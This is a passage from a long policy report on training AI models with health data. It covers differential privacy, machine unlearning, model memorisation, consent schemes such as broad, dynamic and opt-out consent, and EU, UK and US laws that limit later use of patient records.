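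| ε | Most the odds can be multiplied by | Highest level a 1% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks usually achieve much less. At ε = 8, the guarantee alone offers a patient little reassurance, though an attacker may learn almost nothing from the model.

To provide this guarantee during training, the software limits how far any one record can change the weights, then adds random noise to the total change. The noise hides any one patient's influence but mostly averages out over thousands of patients. Developers of large models generally use a looser version, which allows a small probability, δ, that the guarantee fails.

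A guarantee that covers each record gives weaker protection to a patient with several records than one that covers the whole patient. If a patient contributed five heart traces, each protected at ε = 1, the limit for the patient is ε = 5, and the insurer's 1% could rise to 60%. Knolle's study of returning patients found the same weakness in practice. Even with each record protected at ε = 1, memorisation still altered many predictions. When the team protected whole patients instead, memorisation affected no more than two later records at any setting, even ε = 1,000, where the formal limit is meaningless.

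Privacy of this kind reduces accuracy. Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues reported in 2024 that, for a model trained on more than 190,000 chest X-rays, a guarantee of about ε = 8 lowered accuracy from about 90% to 87%, on the pairwise measure used for Delphi-2M. Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues found much larger losses in 2021 on some hospital prediction tasks, and their private models relied more on patterns from the largest patient groups. Patients with rare conditions need this protection most, but predictions for them are likely to lose the most accuracy. Knolle's patient-level models lost accuracy too, but partly because the team had kept only one record per patient, so better methods should reduce the loss.

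A three-point loss may be worth accepting for a model that will leave its secure environment, but it is harder to justify for one that will stay inside. Hospitals have seldom had to make this choice, and Physics World (2026) reports Knolle's concern that they have not widely adopted these tools.

### Taking someone out of a model

When people withdraw from UK Biobank, their data remain in analyses already done. That is easy to accept for a published average, but a trained model is different because people can keep using it to make new predictions. Methods for removing a person's influence from a trained model are called machine unlearning.

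The surest way to remove a person's data from a trained model is to delete their records and retrain the model from scratch. This is practical for a model as small as Delphi-2M but very expensive for the largest ones. An auditor can check that it was done by inspecting the new training data, the code and the logs.

In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to remove a person's data with less retraining. The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. If UK Biobank's volunteers were divided into 20 parts of 25,000, one withdrawal would mean retraining one model, about 5% of the work of retraining all 20. The auditor would also need a register showing which part each person was in.

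Dividing the data into 20 parts and training a separate model on each works well if withdrawals are occasional. After the Xianyu listings, 158 people withdrew. The chance that any given part would have contained none of their data is (19/20)^158, or about 0.03%, so the developer would have had to retrain all 20 models. Dividing the data also hurts predictions for rare diseases. If five volunteers have a condition, most of the models will be trained without a single case.

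Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead, for example by training the model to do worse on the withdrawn record while keeping its performance on others. For some simple models, mathematicians can prove that the result is close to what retraining would produce. For large neural networks, developers usually rely on tests. They compare the adjusted model with a retrained one, if retraining is practical, or check whether membership inference still works. But a model that passes these tests may still be vulnerable to attacks nobody has tried. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* acknowledges this limitation in its own privacy tests. In 2024 Shengyuan Hu and colleagues showed that a little further training could bring back knowledge that language models had supposedly unlearned.

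Inspecting a model's weights can't prove that a patient's data was removed. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that different training data can lead to the same weights, and concluded that an auditor has to verify the removal process. Removing one patient's data can also affect other patients' privacy. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found, also in 2022, that when they removed the most exposed records and retrained the model, some previously safe records became exposed.

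All these methods work only on copies the developer controls. If a hospital in another country has downloaded the old weights, someone has to persuade it to replace them.

### When the law treats a model as personal data

European patients keep their legal rights over personal data contained in a model, including in some cases the right to have it erased, but they lose those rights if the model is anonymous. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data. That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter view in Opinion 28/2024, concluding that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" (quoted in Varytimidou, *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*).

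The Board told regulators to decide case by case. A developer has to show that the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set and the chance of obtaining it through ordinary queries are both insignificant, taking account of all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Developers can support their case with differential privacy and the results of attack tests. Given Knolle's findings, a regulator should not accept an average score as proof, because a model can look safe on average while exposing one patient in ten.

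The opinion also covers models trained unlawfully. A regulator can order a developer to erase the data or even the model. But if the model is truly anonymous, European data protection law doesn't apply to its later use, so a developer might break the law in training and still keep the product. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* explains that if the model isn't anonymous, unlawful training doesn't automatically make its use unlawful, though a hospital that buys it should check how the developer made it.

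The Board's opinion has two large gaps for health data. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, it does not cover the special categories of data, which include health and genetic data, or whether a new purpose for using data is compatible with the original one. These were the main issues in the dispute over Foresight.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who receives them. Their status depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people they describe. A company that receives only a model's weights may now argue that the weights are anonymous to it, even if they are not to the hospital. That November the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into data protection law.

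Other laws offer little guidance on how much memorisation is too much. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act sets no limits on it. Under HIPAA, a hospital that removes a standard list of identifiers must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. The paper suggests that evidence of a model reproducing patients' records could undermine a hospital's claim to have no such knowledge, but how the rule applies to models is uncertain. The National Institutes of Health has been more specific and restricts the sharing of generative models trained on its controlled genomic data.

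### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to destroy models along with the data used to train them. Everalbum, a photo storage company, misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected health information from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. The company paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms built with them.

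These orders remove the incentive to take data without permission, since the company loses the product as well as the data. They are also simpler than unlearning, because nobody has to work out what each person contributed. But checking compliance depends heavily on the company's own account of what it has deleted, as with old copies of UK Biobank data. Neither case involved a foundation model that thousands of others had already downloaded.

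Also, the FTC can act only when a company has deceived people, treated them unfairly or broken a specific law. A hospital that removes patients' names and licenses their records as HIPAA allows has usually done none of these. Many American hospitals are non-profits, over which the FTC has little power.

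## Consent models tested against the cases

By the time the FTC orders a company to delete a model, the company has already used people's data. Consent is supposed to let people refuse beforehand. How well it does this depends on how custodians ask, what they explain and what they do about people who never answer.

### Asking first, or not at all

Study-specific consent tells people the most, but seeking it can be slow and expensive and can make research misleading. In 2004, Jack Tu and colleagues described how nurses in Canadian hospitals asked stroke patients to let a research registry use their records. Only 39% joined in the first phase and 51% in the second, partly because many patients died or went home before a nurse could ask. About 7% of those who joined died in hospital, compared with 22% of the others, so the registry made strokes look far less deadly than they are. Seeking consent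 cost about 500,000 Canadian dollars over two years. The registry later collected records without asking for consent.

de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies that had sought permission to reuse medical records. On average, 84% of people agreed when they had to opt in. The only study to try both methods, by Berry and colleagues in Australia, asked parents to let researchers link their children's vaccination and hospital records. When parents had to opt in, 21% of the children were included. When parents had to opt out, 95.6% were. If the two groups of parents were alike, about three-quarters would have gone along with whatever the researchers assumed, and their silence says little about what they wanted.

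Some programmes rely on a law or an ethics committee to decide for patients instead of asking for their consent. *A user-driven consent platform for health data sharing in digital health applications* gives the example of the cancer registry in Saxony, Germany, to which doctors must report every case they diagnose. Patients may object, but an objection only restricts the use of data that directly identify them. A registry like this avoids the Canadian problem of missing patients who die, and spends nothing on seeking consent.

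### Broad consent

Neamțu and colleagues write that broad consent is still the internationally endorsed default for biobanks. UK Biobank invited about 9 million people by post, and 5.5% joined. Anna Fry and colleagues reported in 2017 that death rates among the older volunteers were about half those of the general population.

BeoNet-Halle, a German database of GP records, has the opposite bias. Practices supply anonymous data on their patients, and researchers can use more detailed, coded records only for patients who sign a broad consent form. *Health disparities and selection bias in obtaining broad consent* (Brütting, Moser and colleagues, 2025) reports that the database held anonymous data on 112,799 patients, of whom 473 had signed. Most of the patients had probably never been asked. In the one practice studied, 439 (about 9%) of the 5,034 patients seen in 2022 had agreed, but staff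 did not record how many refused.

The patients who signed were sicker. About 76% had a chronic condition, compared with 52% of the others. They also had 15 contacts a year with their doctors, while the others had nine. People who visit often have more chances to be asked, and may care more about research.

### Tiered and dynamic consent

Tiered consent lets people accept some uses and refuse others. The best evidence on tiered consent and dynamic consent comes from the same two programmes.

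CHRIS, a study of 13,393 adults in the Italian Alps, has used dynamic consent since 2011. To join, people had to accept some terms, such as storage of their samples, but they could choose whether the study shared their data and what would happen to the data after their death. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that 99.7% let research partners use their coded data. About 5% wanted their data and samples destroyed if they died or lost mental capacity, an option that UK Biobank's form does not offer.

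Only 22 people changed any of their choices between 2011 and 2018, half of them within 18 days of joining. Running the system also took less staff time than critics might expect. Early on, the study replaced its staff's 20-minute explanation with a film and a five-minute conversation, which saves 2,500 hours of staff time for every 10,000 participants. Staff thought participants understood more, because they asked fewer and better questions, but nobody reported testing this.

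CTRL, an Australian website for people in a study of inherited heart conditions, attracted much less interest. *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that 15.5% of people registered when invited on joining the study, and 11.8% when invited later by email. CTRL's lower uptake is partly due to its design. CHRIS participants made their choices at the study centre as part of joining, while *‘CTRL’*, an earlier description of the website, explains that people had usually already consented on paper and had to register by themselves afterwards.

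The 91 people who registered made choices that a broad consent form would not have recorded. While 82% allowed universities to use their samples and data, only 45% allowed companies to. Nearly two-thirds asked to be told whenever the study shared their data. The study notified 50 of them, and none logged back in. Surveys found no difference in knowledge or trust between people who used CTRL and people who didn't, though the numbers were too small to prove much.

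Participants may have left their choices unchanged because they were content or because they had forgotten about them, and neither study shows which. An expert group on brain tissue grown from stem cells considered dynamic consent and declined to recommend it widely. The group predicted in *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research* that researchers would avoid cells whose donors might change their minds. AI developers would have the same reason to prefer data that nobody can withdraw.

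*Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* proposes a compromise called dynamic broad consent. People give broad consent once, then receive regular news of planned and finished studies and can withdraw from any of them. This looks like the best model for a large biobank, because it costs little more than a newsletter and few people will leave if they behave as they did in Australia and Italy. However, it has not been tried on the scale of a national health service, and *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* leaves open whether any form of dynamic consent can work on that scale.

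### England's opt-outs

In 2013 NHS England announced care.data, a plan to copy GP records into a central database and link them to hospital records. Patients who objected had to tell their GP. The NHS sent a leaflet to every household in January 2014, but the leaflet did not name the scheme or include an opt-out form. In a BBC poll, fewer than a third of people remembered getting it. NHS England paused care.data within weeks and abandoned it in 2016.

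By then more than a million people had opted out. They could stop their records from leaving the GP practice (a type 1 opt-out), stop the central NHS data body from passing on their information (type 2), or both. The central body failed to act on about 700,000 type 2 objections for more than a year. In 2018 the national data opt-out replaced type 2, and the government admitted that a software supplier's error had left another 150,000 objections unenforced.

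The government tried again in May 2021 with General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a plan to collect coded GP records from across England. Patients had about six weeks to object. In *NHS national data opt-outs*, Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) counted 1.34 million new national opt-outs in June, which raised the opt-out rate from 2.77% to 4.97% of patients. Ministers postponed the plan, and by late July they had dropped the start date.

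Many of those people may have chosen the wrong opt-out. According to medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026), the type 1 opt-out keeps records inside the practice, but NHS England clearly signposted only the national one. Type 1 opt-outs rose by only about a quarter, to 3.3%. The pandemic collection of GP records honoured type 1 opt-outs and ignored national ones, medConfidential says, so someone who registered only a national opt-out in 2021 could have had their GP records used to train Foresight.

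The national opt-out rate was 5.62% at the end of May 2026, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. But in the tracker's survey of 1,279 people across the UK, 27% believed they had opted out, and most of them must have been wrong. Another 36% did not know they could opt out.

Opt-outs have risen again because of Palantir, the company that runs the Federated Data Platform, which brings NHS data together. The health innovation minister, James Frith, told MPs in August that about 60,000 people had opted out in four months and that he was worried about mistrust of the company (*Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, Stanciuc, 2026). Those 60,000 people are about 0.1% of the population.

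These new opt-outs do not keep anyone's data off the platform. In February the government had replied to Gemma Smith's petition, *Introduce an NHS data opt-out & require a consultation for system expansions* (2026), that the national opt-out does not cover data used for patients' own care, anonymised data or data the NHS is legally required to process. It said everything on the platform falls into one of these groups. People who want to keep their records away from Palantir have to object under data protection law instead. By the end of September, 44,000 had done so, according to Stanciuc's *Palantir NHS data platform* (2026).

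The exception for anonymised data may be the most important for AI. If a custodian decides that records without names are anonymous, it can train a model on them without checking who has opted out. The technology secretary described Foresight's data as anonymised.

### Who is missing

When some people refuse, the remaining records may no longer represent the population. Suppose that 10,000 people in a city of 100,000 have depression, a true prevalence of 10%. If 5,000 people opt out and 20% of them have depression, the data lose 1,000 of the 10,000 cases. Researchers then find 9,000 cases among 95,000 people, or about 9.5%. If *p* is the true prevalence, *o* the share who opt out and *q* the prevalence among them, the data will show:

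(*p* − *oq*) / (1 − *o*)

If 20% of people opted out instead, the data would show 7.5%. A bigger dataset would make this figure more precise but would not correct it, because the same kinds of people would still be missing. An AI model trained on the records of 50 million people would therefore still learn the wrong figure.

Opt-outs can also make unrelated diseases appear linked. Tazare and colleagues use the example of anxiety and a rare cancer. Suppose that 5% of people with neither condition opt out, along with 25% of people with only one and 45% of people with both. In the remaining data, people with anxiety would have about 7% lower odds of the cancer, even if anxiety has no effect on it. Researchers can adjust for age and sex, since the NHS publishes opt-out rates for both, but they cannot see the illnesses of people who have opted out.

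The kinds of people who refuse differ from study to study. In England in June 2021, women had opted out more often than men (5.5% against 4.4%), and people in their thirties more than any other age group. Rates varied from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, with no clear link to poverty. In the opt-in studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed, people who agreed were more often male, richer and better educated. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than average and BeoNet's are sicker, so nobody can apply a standard correction.

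medConfidential argues that opt-outs have done research no material harm, because researchers would have published the evidence if they had any. That puts too much weight on silence, since the data needed to measure the harm are the data people have withheld. But at 5% the damage is probably small for most studies. Tazare and colleagues calculate that a study with an 80% chance of detecting a change in a rare cancer would still have a 78% chance if 5% of people opted out at random, and 71% if 20% did. An opt-in scheme that reaches one patient in ten is a much bigger problem for research than England's opt-outs.

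### Would better consent have helped?

A consent model would have protected people in the cases described so far only if it told them about the later use, let them refuse it, made withdrawal effective and bound whoever held the data next. Specific consent does the first two well. Tiered consent lets people refuse any use the form lists, and dynamic consent can extend that choice to uses nobody had thought of, provided people read the messages about them. Broad consent gives people one chance to refuse, before anyone knows what the uses will be. An opt-out protects only those who have heard of it and whose objection covers the use, while use without consent offers no choice unless the law adds one.

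Under any of these models, a custodian can delete its own copy when someone withdraws, but it may have no power over copies elsewhere. None of the models can bind a court or a legislature.

| Case and basis for collection | Did people know of the later use? | Could they refuse? | Would withdrawal have worked? | Was the next holder or the state bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey newborn samples (state law) | No | Only the whole test, on religious grounds | Only if the state destroyed the card before police asked | No, a subpoena was enough |
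| Medicaid (condition of cover) | No, officials had promised the opposite | Only by going without cover | Not for files already sent | Partly, by a court order covering 22 states |
| 23andMe sale (company terms) | Only if they read the privacy statement | By not buying a test | Yes, except for finished research and stolen data | Yes, by the conditions of this sale |
| UK Biobank listings (broad consent) | No | Only by not joining | Not for copies already taken | By contract, but some users broke the rules |
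| Foresight (legal duty on GPs) | No | Only by a type 1 opt-out | Only by retraining the model | By a direction that a minister can change |

Better consent would have made the most difference in New Jersey. If the state had needed parents' permission to store the blood, and the boy's parents had refused, there would have been no sample for police to subpoena. Asking patients about Foresight would at least have exposed the dispute over its purpose before training began. But better consent would not have stopped a postgraduate in China from borrowing a login, and Medicaid cannot let applicants withhold their addresses, because it needs that information to decide who qualifies.

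In the 23andMe case, five states wanted the company to get each customer's consent before the sale. If customers had answered at the rate CTRL achieved by email, about 1.5 million of the remaining 13 million would have agreed. The buyer would have lost most of what it was paying for, and many of the customers left out would never have opened the email.

### Relatives and broken promises

Some critics conclude that individual consent is the wrong tool for genetic data. A person who uploads a DNA profile makes hundreds of relatives easier to find without their having a say. Requiring everyone's agreement would be unworkable. If someone has 200 relatives and each is 99% likely to agree, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^200, or about 13%. *Reimagining Data Governance for AI* (Verhulst, Zable and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about other data that describe whole communities, and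 proposes that communities set terms for reuse together, in addition to individual consent.

The critics also point out that the law can override a custodian's promises. Medicaid made a promise on its website that it may never have had the power to keep, and Singapore's ministers made one without checking the criminal code.

Consent still matters, although both objections show that it is not enough. Using people's bodies or medical histories without asking can wrong them even if no harm follows, which is why Henrietta Lacks's case still angers people more than 70 years later. The court that denied John Moore ownership of his cells still let him sue his doctor for failing to disclose a research and financial interest in them. People also keep an interest in their own DNA even when their relatives have one too.

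The claim that consent protects trust is harder to assess. care.data and the 2021 plan both failed after patients felt that the government had gone behind their backs. Officials had wanted to save time by not asking properly, and they ended up with no database. In Understanding Patient Data's survey, 64% of people who said they had opted out were confident that the NHS protects their data, compared with 52% of all respondents. Having a choice may have reassured them, but most had not actually opted out, so much of their confidence rested on a mistake. medConfidential cites polling in which nearly half of people said they would opt out after hearing a neutral explanation of the current rules.

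That kind of trust is easily lost. A custodian is better off admitting what it cannot control, as UK Biobank did when it warned volunteers about court orders.

### A consent form for AI training

People who agree to research have not necessarily agreed to AI. In the same survey, 45% supported the use of patient data for research, but only 35% supported using them to develop AI and digital tools. *The need to develop health data transaction disclosure requirements* (2026) warns that including patients in AI training unless they opt out may undermine informed consent. An honest form for a model that stays in a secure data environment might read:

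> We want to use your health record to train an AI model that predicts illness. We cannot list everything that approved users may later ask it to predict. The model will stay in our secure system, and nobody may take a copy. It may retain details of unusual records. We will test for this and publish the results. If you withdraw, we will delete your record and leave it out of the next version, but doctors will keep using the current version for up to two years. A company is paying us for access and may profit from what it learns. A new owner of our organisation would have to keep these terms. A court could order us to hand over your record. If we use your DNA, the results may also reveal something about your relatives.

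A custodian that planned to release the model weights would have to replace the third sentence with something like "Anyone who downloads the model can use it for any purpose, and we will not be able to get it back." Many patients would probably refuse, with good reason. The form also does not help with records that hospitals collected decades ago, unless somebody contacts the patients again.

Custodians need a way to keep these choices attached to the data. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body, publishes the Data Use Ontology, a set of machine-readable consent codes. One of the codes permits health and medical research, and another excludes commercial use. If a dataset carries both, software can approve a university's request to study asthma and reject a drug company's. CTRL based its consent questions on this standard.

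The codes work well for ordinary research. Moran Cabili and colleagues tested them in 2021 at the Broad Institute, an American genetics centre, and expressed the consent terms of 118 of 123 datasets. The software's decisions on 52 research proposals all matched those of the human committee.

These consent codes are less well suited to AI. The version published in 2021 has a code that forbids using data to develop general methods, including algorithms, but none that distinguishes training a model from releasing its weights. Such codes would be easy to add, but it would be harder to decide which code the finished model should carry when patients have made different choices. If a hospital trained one model on the data of everyone who registered with CTRL, selling it would go against the wishes of the 55% who did not allow commercial use. The hospital could apply the strictest patient's terms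 to the whole model, or train a second model without those patients, though it would be less accurate and perhaps biased.

A code is also only a label that lets honest users see what patients agreed to. It would not have stopped the people who put UK Biobank's records up for sale.

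## Laws that limit later use

A consent code works only if something makes people obey it. A custodian can promise to follow the code, write it into a contract with everyone who receives the data, or rely on a statute.

Of promises, contracts and statutes, promises are the weakest protection, as Medicaid members discovered. A contract binds only those who sign it, so UK Biobank could cut off hospitals linked to the Xianyu listings, but its contracts would not bind anyone who bought a stolen file. A statute also applies to people who never signed an agreement, and legislators can write it to bind police and ministers, as Singapore's did after the dispute over contact tracing.

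Statutes can also weaken protection for the people whose data is held, by requiring a custodian to share what it had promised to withhold. A judge interpreted the 1952 immigration law this way in the Medicaid case.

### Research and reuse in European law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a hospital that wants to reuse a patient's liver test results must usually compare the new purpose with the original one. It considers how closely the purposes are linked, what the patient would expect, how sensitive the data are, what harm could follow and what safeguards it can offer. Using the results to advertise supplements would almost certainly fail this assessment. Health and genetic data also need a special justification, such as the patient's explicit consent or a national law on research.

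The law makes it easier to reuse data for scientific research. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's guide, quotes the current rule, under which such reuse shall "not be considered to be incompatible with the initial purposes". The hospital can therefore skip comparing the new purpose with the original one if it has safeguards, such as using no more data than the study needs and replacing names with codes. It still needs the special justification for using health data, which countries provide in different ways. Danish law provided it for the test of Delphi-2M.

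The GDPR does little to stop police from obtaining health and genetic data. It lets national laws require disclosure for criminal investigations, and a separate directive covers what police do with the data afterwards. Sweden's own biobank law protected its newborn samples from investigators.

### Permits under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation, which the EU adopted in February 2025, requires hospitals, insurers, registries and biobanks to supply their data to approved users. It covers medical records, insurance claims, genetic data, and data from wellness apps and research cohorts (full text on EUR-Lex). Individual researchers and businesses with fewer than ten staff are exempt unless their country decides otherwise, which could leave out many small doctors' practices.

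Suppose a Dutch start-up wants to train a model that predicts kidney failure, using hospital records from the Netherlands and Denmark. It sends one application to the Dutch health data access body, a public authority that each country must set up, and the Danish body receives it automatically. The start-up names everyone who will see the data and explains why anonymous data would not be enough. Each body has three months to decide. The hospitals then have three months to supply the records, and the access body normally has two more months to make them available. The start-up could wait eight months, or longer if the authorities use their extensions.

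A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once for up to ten more. The start-up works in a secure environment under individual logins, and the access body checks that nobody downloads personal data. UK Biobank's platform lacked these controls. Access bodies must also publish every permit and refusal with reasons, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2022). A company that takes personal data out, or tries to re-identify someone, risks a fine of €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

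Permitted purposes include public health, official statistics, teaching and scientific research, though only public bodies can apply for the first two. Research can include product development and the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", provided it serves public health or the quality of care and aims to benefit people such as patients. Users may not advertise with the data, develop harmful products such as tobacco, or make decisions that hurt the people concerned. An insurer could get a permit to study heart disease but could not use the data to raise premiums for a person or a group. These rules are clearer than UK Biobank's disputed phrase "health-related research".

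People can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can opt back in later. But opting out does not affect existing permits. Someone who opts out the day after the start-up gets its permit could have their records used for another ten years, perhaps 20. Countries may also let public bodies use opted-out records for important public purposes. And a custodian that can no longer tell whose records are whose does not have to re-identify them to honour an opt-out.

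The regulation takes precedence over national ethical rules that require consent, so a company with a permit might be able to get data from a biobank that promised volunteers it would share only with universities. Countries may add protections for genetic and biobank data, and some will probably ask for consent. In countries that don't, whether volunteers opt out will affect how their data is reused more than the consent form they signed.

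The regulation gives police and courts no new access and leaves their existing powers unchanged. Police cannot apply for a permit, but a country that already lets them demand hospital records can continue to allow it.

Countries must name their access bodies by 26 March 2027. Permits and the opt-out start on 26 March 2029 for most records, including biobank records, and on 26 March 2031 for genetic data and data from clinical trials and research cohorts.

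By then, access bodies will have to decide whether the weights of a trained model are anonymous, because a developer can take only non-personal data out of the secure environment. Europe's privacy regulators left that question to be decided case by case. If an access body decides that the weights are anonymous, the bans on insurance and hiring uses might not cover the model, because they apply to "electronic health data obtained via a data permit". A developer could also argue that it has to release the weights, because users must publish their results within 18 months.

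### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital rules. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and can negotiate with the member states only after that. The existing rules apply until those negotiations finish.

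Under the Commission's draft, reuse for research would be compatible with the original purpose regardless of the usual comparison between the new and original purposes. This is a small change from current law, but it would make the definition of research more important. Neither the GDPR nor any other EU law defines research in its binding provisions (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*).

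The Commission's definition of research would include applying existing knowledge in new ways and would allow a commercial aim. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that large-scale AI development could then pass as research. A paper from the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed stricter principles, including independence, ethical standards and results that others can verify. A company could still meet these if it let its scientists publish their findings, but would have more difficulty if it kept its model and test results secret. Business groups complain that the Council's wording would in effect shut companies out. In its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, Science Europe, an association of research funders, welcomes the Council's progress but wants the definition to depend on methods rather than expected benefits, so that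 basic research qualifies.

The Council's approach is better for health data. If companies want to use records without asking patients, on the grounds that research benefits everyone, it is reasonable to expect them to let others check the research.

The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which would have put more coded records outside the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities had objected to the change, and White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council refused it.

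The Council would let companies train AI models on personal data if they have a "legitimate interest", meaning a business or other reason that outweighs the effect on people, who could object. noyb's *AI* (2026), from an Austrian privacy group, calls this "digital expropriation". The data protection authorities thought the provision unnecessary, according to a conference summary, *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. A legitimate interest alone would not be enough for medical records, which would still need their special justification. The Council would also allow some sensitive data in AI training under new safeguards. The Commission designed its version of that exception for sensitive details that end up in a training set by accident, so a developer that deliberately trains on hospital records should not be able to rely on it. The final text needs to keep the distinction between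 accidental and deliberate use.

### Britain's 2025 Act

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it. According to the official notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025), research counts as scientific if it "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or not. Public health studies must also be in the public interest.

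The Act gives broad consent a firmer legal footing. If researchers cannot fully specify their purposes at the start, people can consent to an area of research, as long as such consent fits recognised ethical standards. Where the research allows, people must also be able to consent to only part of it. UK Biobank did not offer that choice, although it could argue that its kind of study would not work with partial consent.

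These provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to RPC's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 commencement update*. The Information Commissioner's Office consulted on guidance until late April, and Stephenson Harwood's *Are we moving towards a more permissive UK framework for life sciences* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft in July. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Using personal data in research* stresses that organisations must assess each reuse separately.

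The Act would not have settled the argument about Foresight. Training a model to predict illness easily counts as scientific research, but a general definition of research does not remove the COVID-19 limit on the GP records. Doctors also owe patients a separate duty of confidence. The Act does little to limit police use, because it adds detecting crime to the purposes that count as compatible with the original one. Extra conditions apply to data that people gave by consent. The Act allows custodians to disclose data in such cases but does not require them to.

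Britain has no equivalent of the European permit law. In April 2025 the government and Wellcome announced up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service, a single place where researchers could apply for NHS data. The service should shorten the wait for access and can apply the same security everywhere. But the announcement only committed money, and did not ban any uses or introduce fines. If the service relies on policy and contracts for its bans and fines, a later minister could change them as easily as Wes Streeting changed the purpose of the pandemic dataset.

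### The American patchwork

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Its rules depend on who holds the data, how they got it, and sometimes which state the person lives in.

HIPAA has exceptions for law enforcement and does not cover most health apps or consumer DNA companies. It also stops applying to a record once a hospital de-identifies it. To do this, the hospital can either have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small or remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and most of the ZIP code. The list does not mention DNA sequences. The hospital may then sell the de-identified record or train a model on it, and HIPAA does not forbid a buyer from trying to identify the patient.

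Legislators and regulators have begun to close this gap. In 2020, California banned the re-identification of de-identified health records and required contracts for their sale to forbid it. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' health and genetic data to China and five other countries, even if the data are de-identified. For genomes, "bulk" means data on more than 100 people. The government evidently believes a genome can be harmful in a rival's hands even with names removed, so it is odd that HIPAA lets hospitals treat such a genome as harmless.

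Research data can have much stronger protection under a Certificate of Confidentiality, which forbids researchers to disclose identifiable, sensitive information about participants in court or any other official proceeding unless the participant agrees. Congress created the certificates in 1970 so that drug users could take part in studies without fear of arrest. In 1973 New York's highest court relied on this law to let a methadone clinic withhold photographs of its patients from prosecutors investigating a murder. Under a 2016 law, federally funded studies that collect such information receive a certificate automatically, and researchers must refuse demands they could previously choose to obey. The protection covers DNA if there is even a very small risk of identifying someone, and it applies to every copy of the protected information.

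If the New Jersey boy's blood had been in a federally funded study, a certificate of confidentiality should have protected it from a subpoena. No certificate applied because the blood was stored at a screening laboratory. Certificates also don't cover Medicaid's billing records. Outside legal proceedings, they allow disclosures that another law requires, such as reports of infectious disease. A federal agency that held research data could use this exception to argue that the 1952 immigration law requires it to share names and addresses. Congress should rule out that argument before anyone makes it.

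Certificates prevent disclosure, whereas the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 limits how genetic information is used after disclosure. It bars health insurers, and employers with at least 15 staff, from using people's genetic information against them, but it does not stop police from using DNA to identify a suspect. In 2015 two warehouse workers in Georgia won a case under the Act after their employer took cheek swabs to find out who had been leaving faeces in the building.

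The Act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, though Florida extended protection to these for its residents in 2020. It also protects only the person whose genetic information is being used. If an insurer applied a model trained on volunteers' DNA to a customer's age and blood pressure, the Act would not protect the customer, because the insurer would not be using the customer's genetic information.

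### State genetic privacy laws

More than a dozen states have passed laws on consumer DNA tests. Most require a company to get express consent before testing someone's DNA, and separate consent before sharing the results or using them for research. Customers can usually have their data deleted and samples destroyed. These laws often exempt hospitals and de-identified data, and some exempt non-profits. A buyer may also avoid the consent requirement, as in the 23andMe sale.

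Only public officials can enforce California's consumer DNA law, while Illinois has let individuals sue since 1998. Illinois sets damages at $2,500 for a careless violation and $15,000 for a reckless or deliberate one, so a company that carelessly shared the data of 10,000 people could owe $25 million.

Two states limited police searches of genealogy databases in 2021. Montana generally requires a search warrant. Maryland requires a judge's approval, restricts searches to serious crimes such as murder and rape, and allows police to use only sites that tell customers about such searches and get their agreement. Investigators can face criminal charges for some violations of Maryland's law, which makes it a much stronger deterrent than a website's terms. But the Maryland law governs investigations in that state, and a state cannot normally control how the FBI runs a federal investigation elsewhere.

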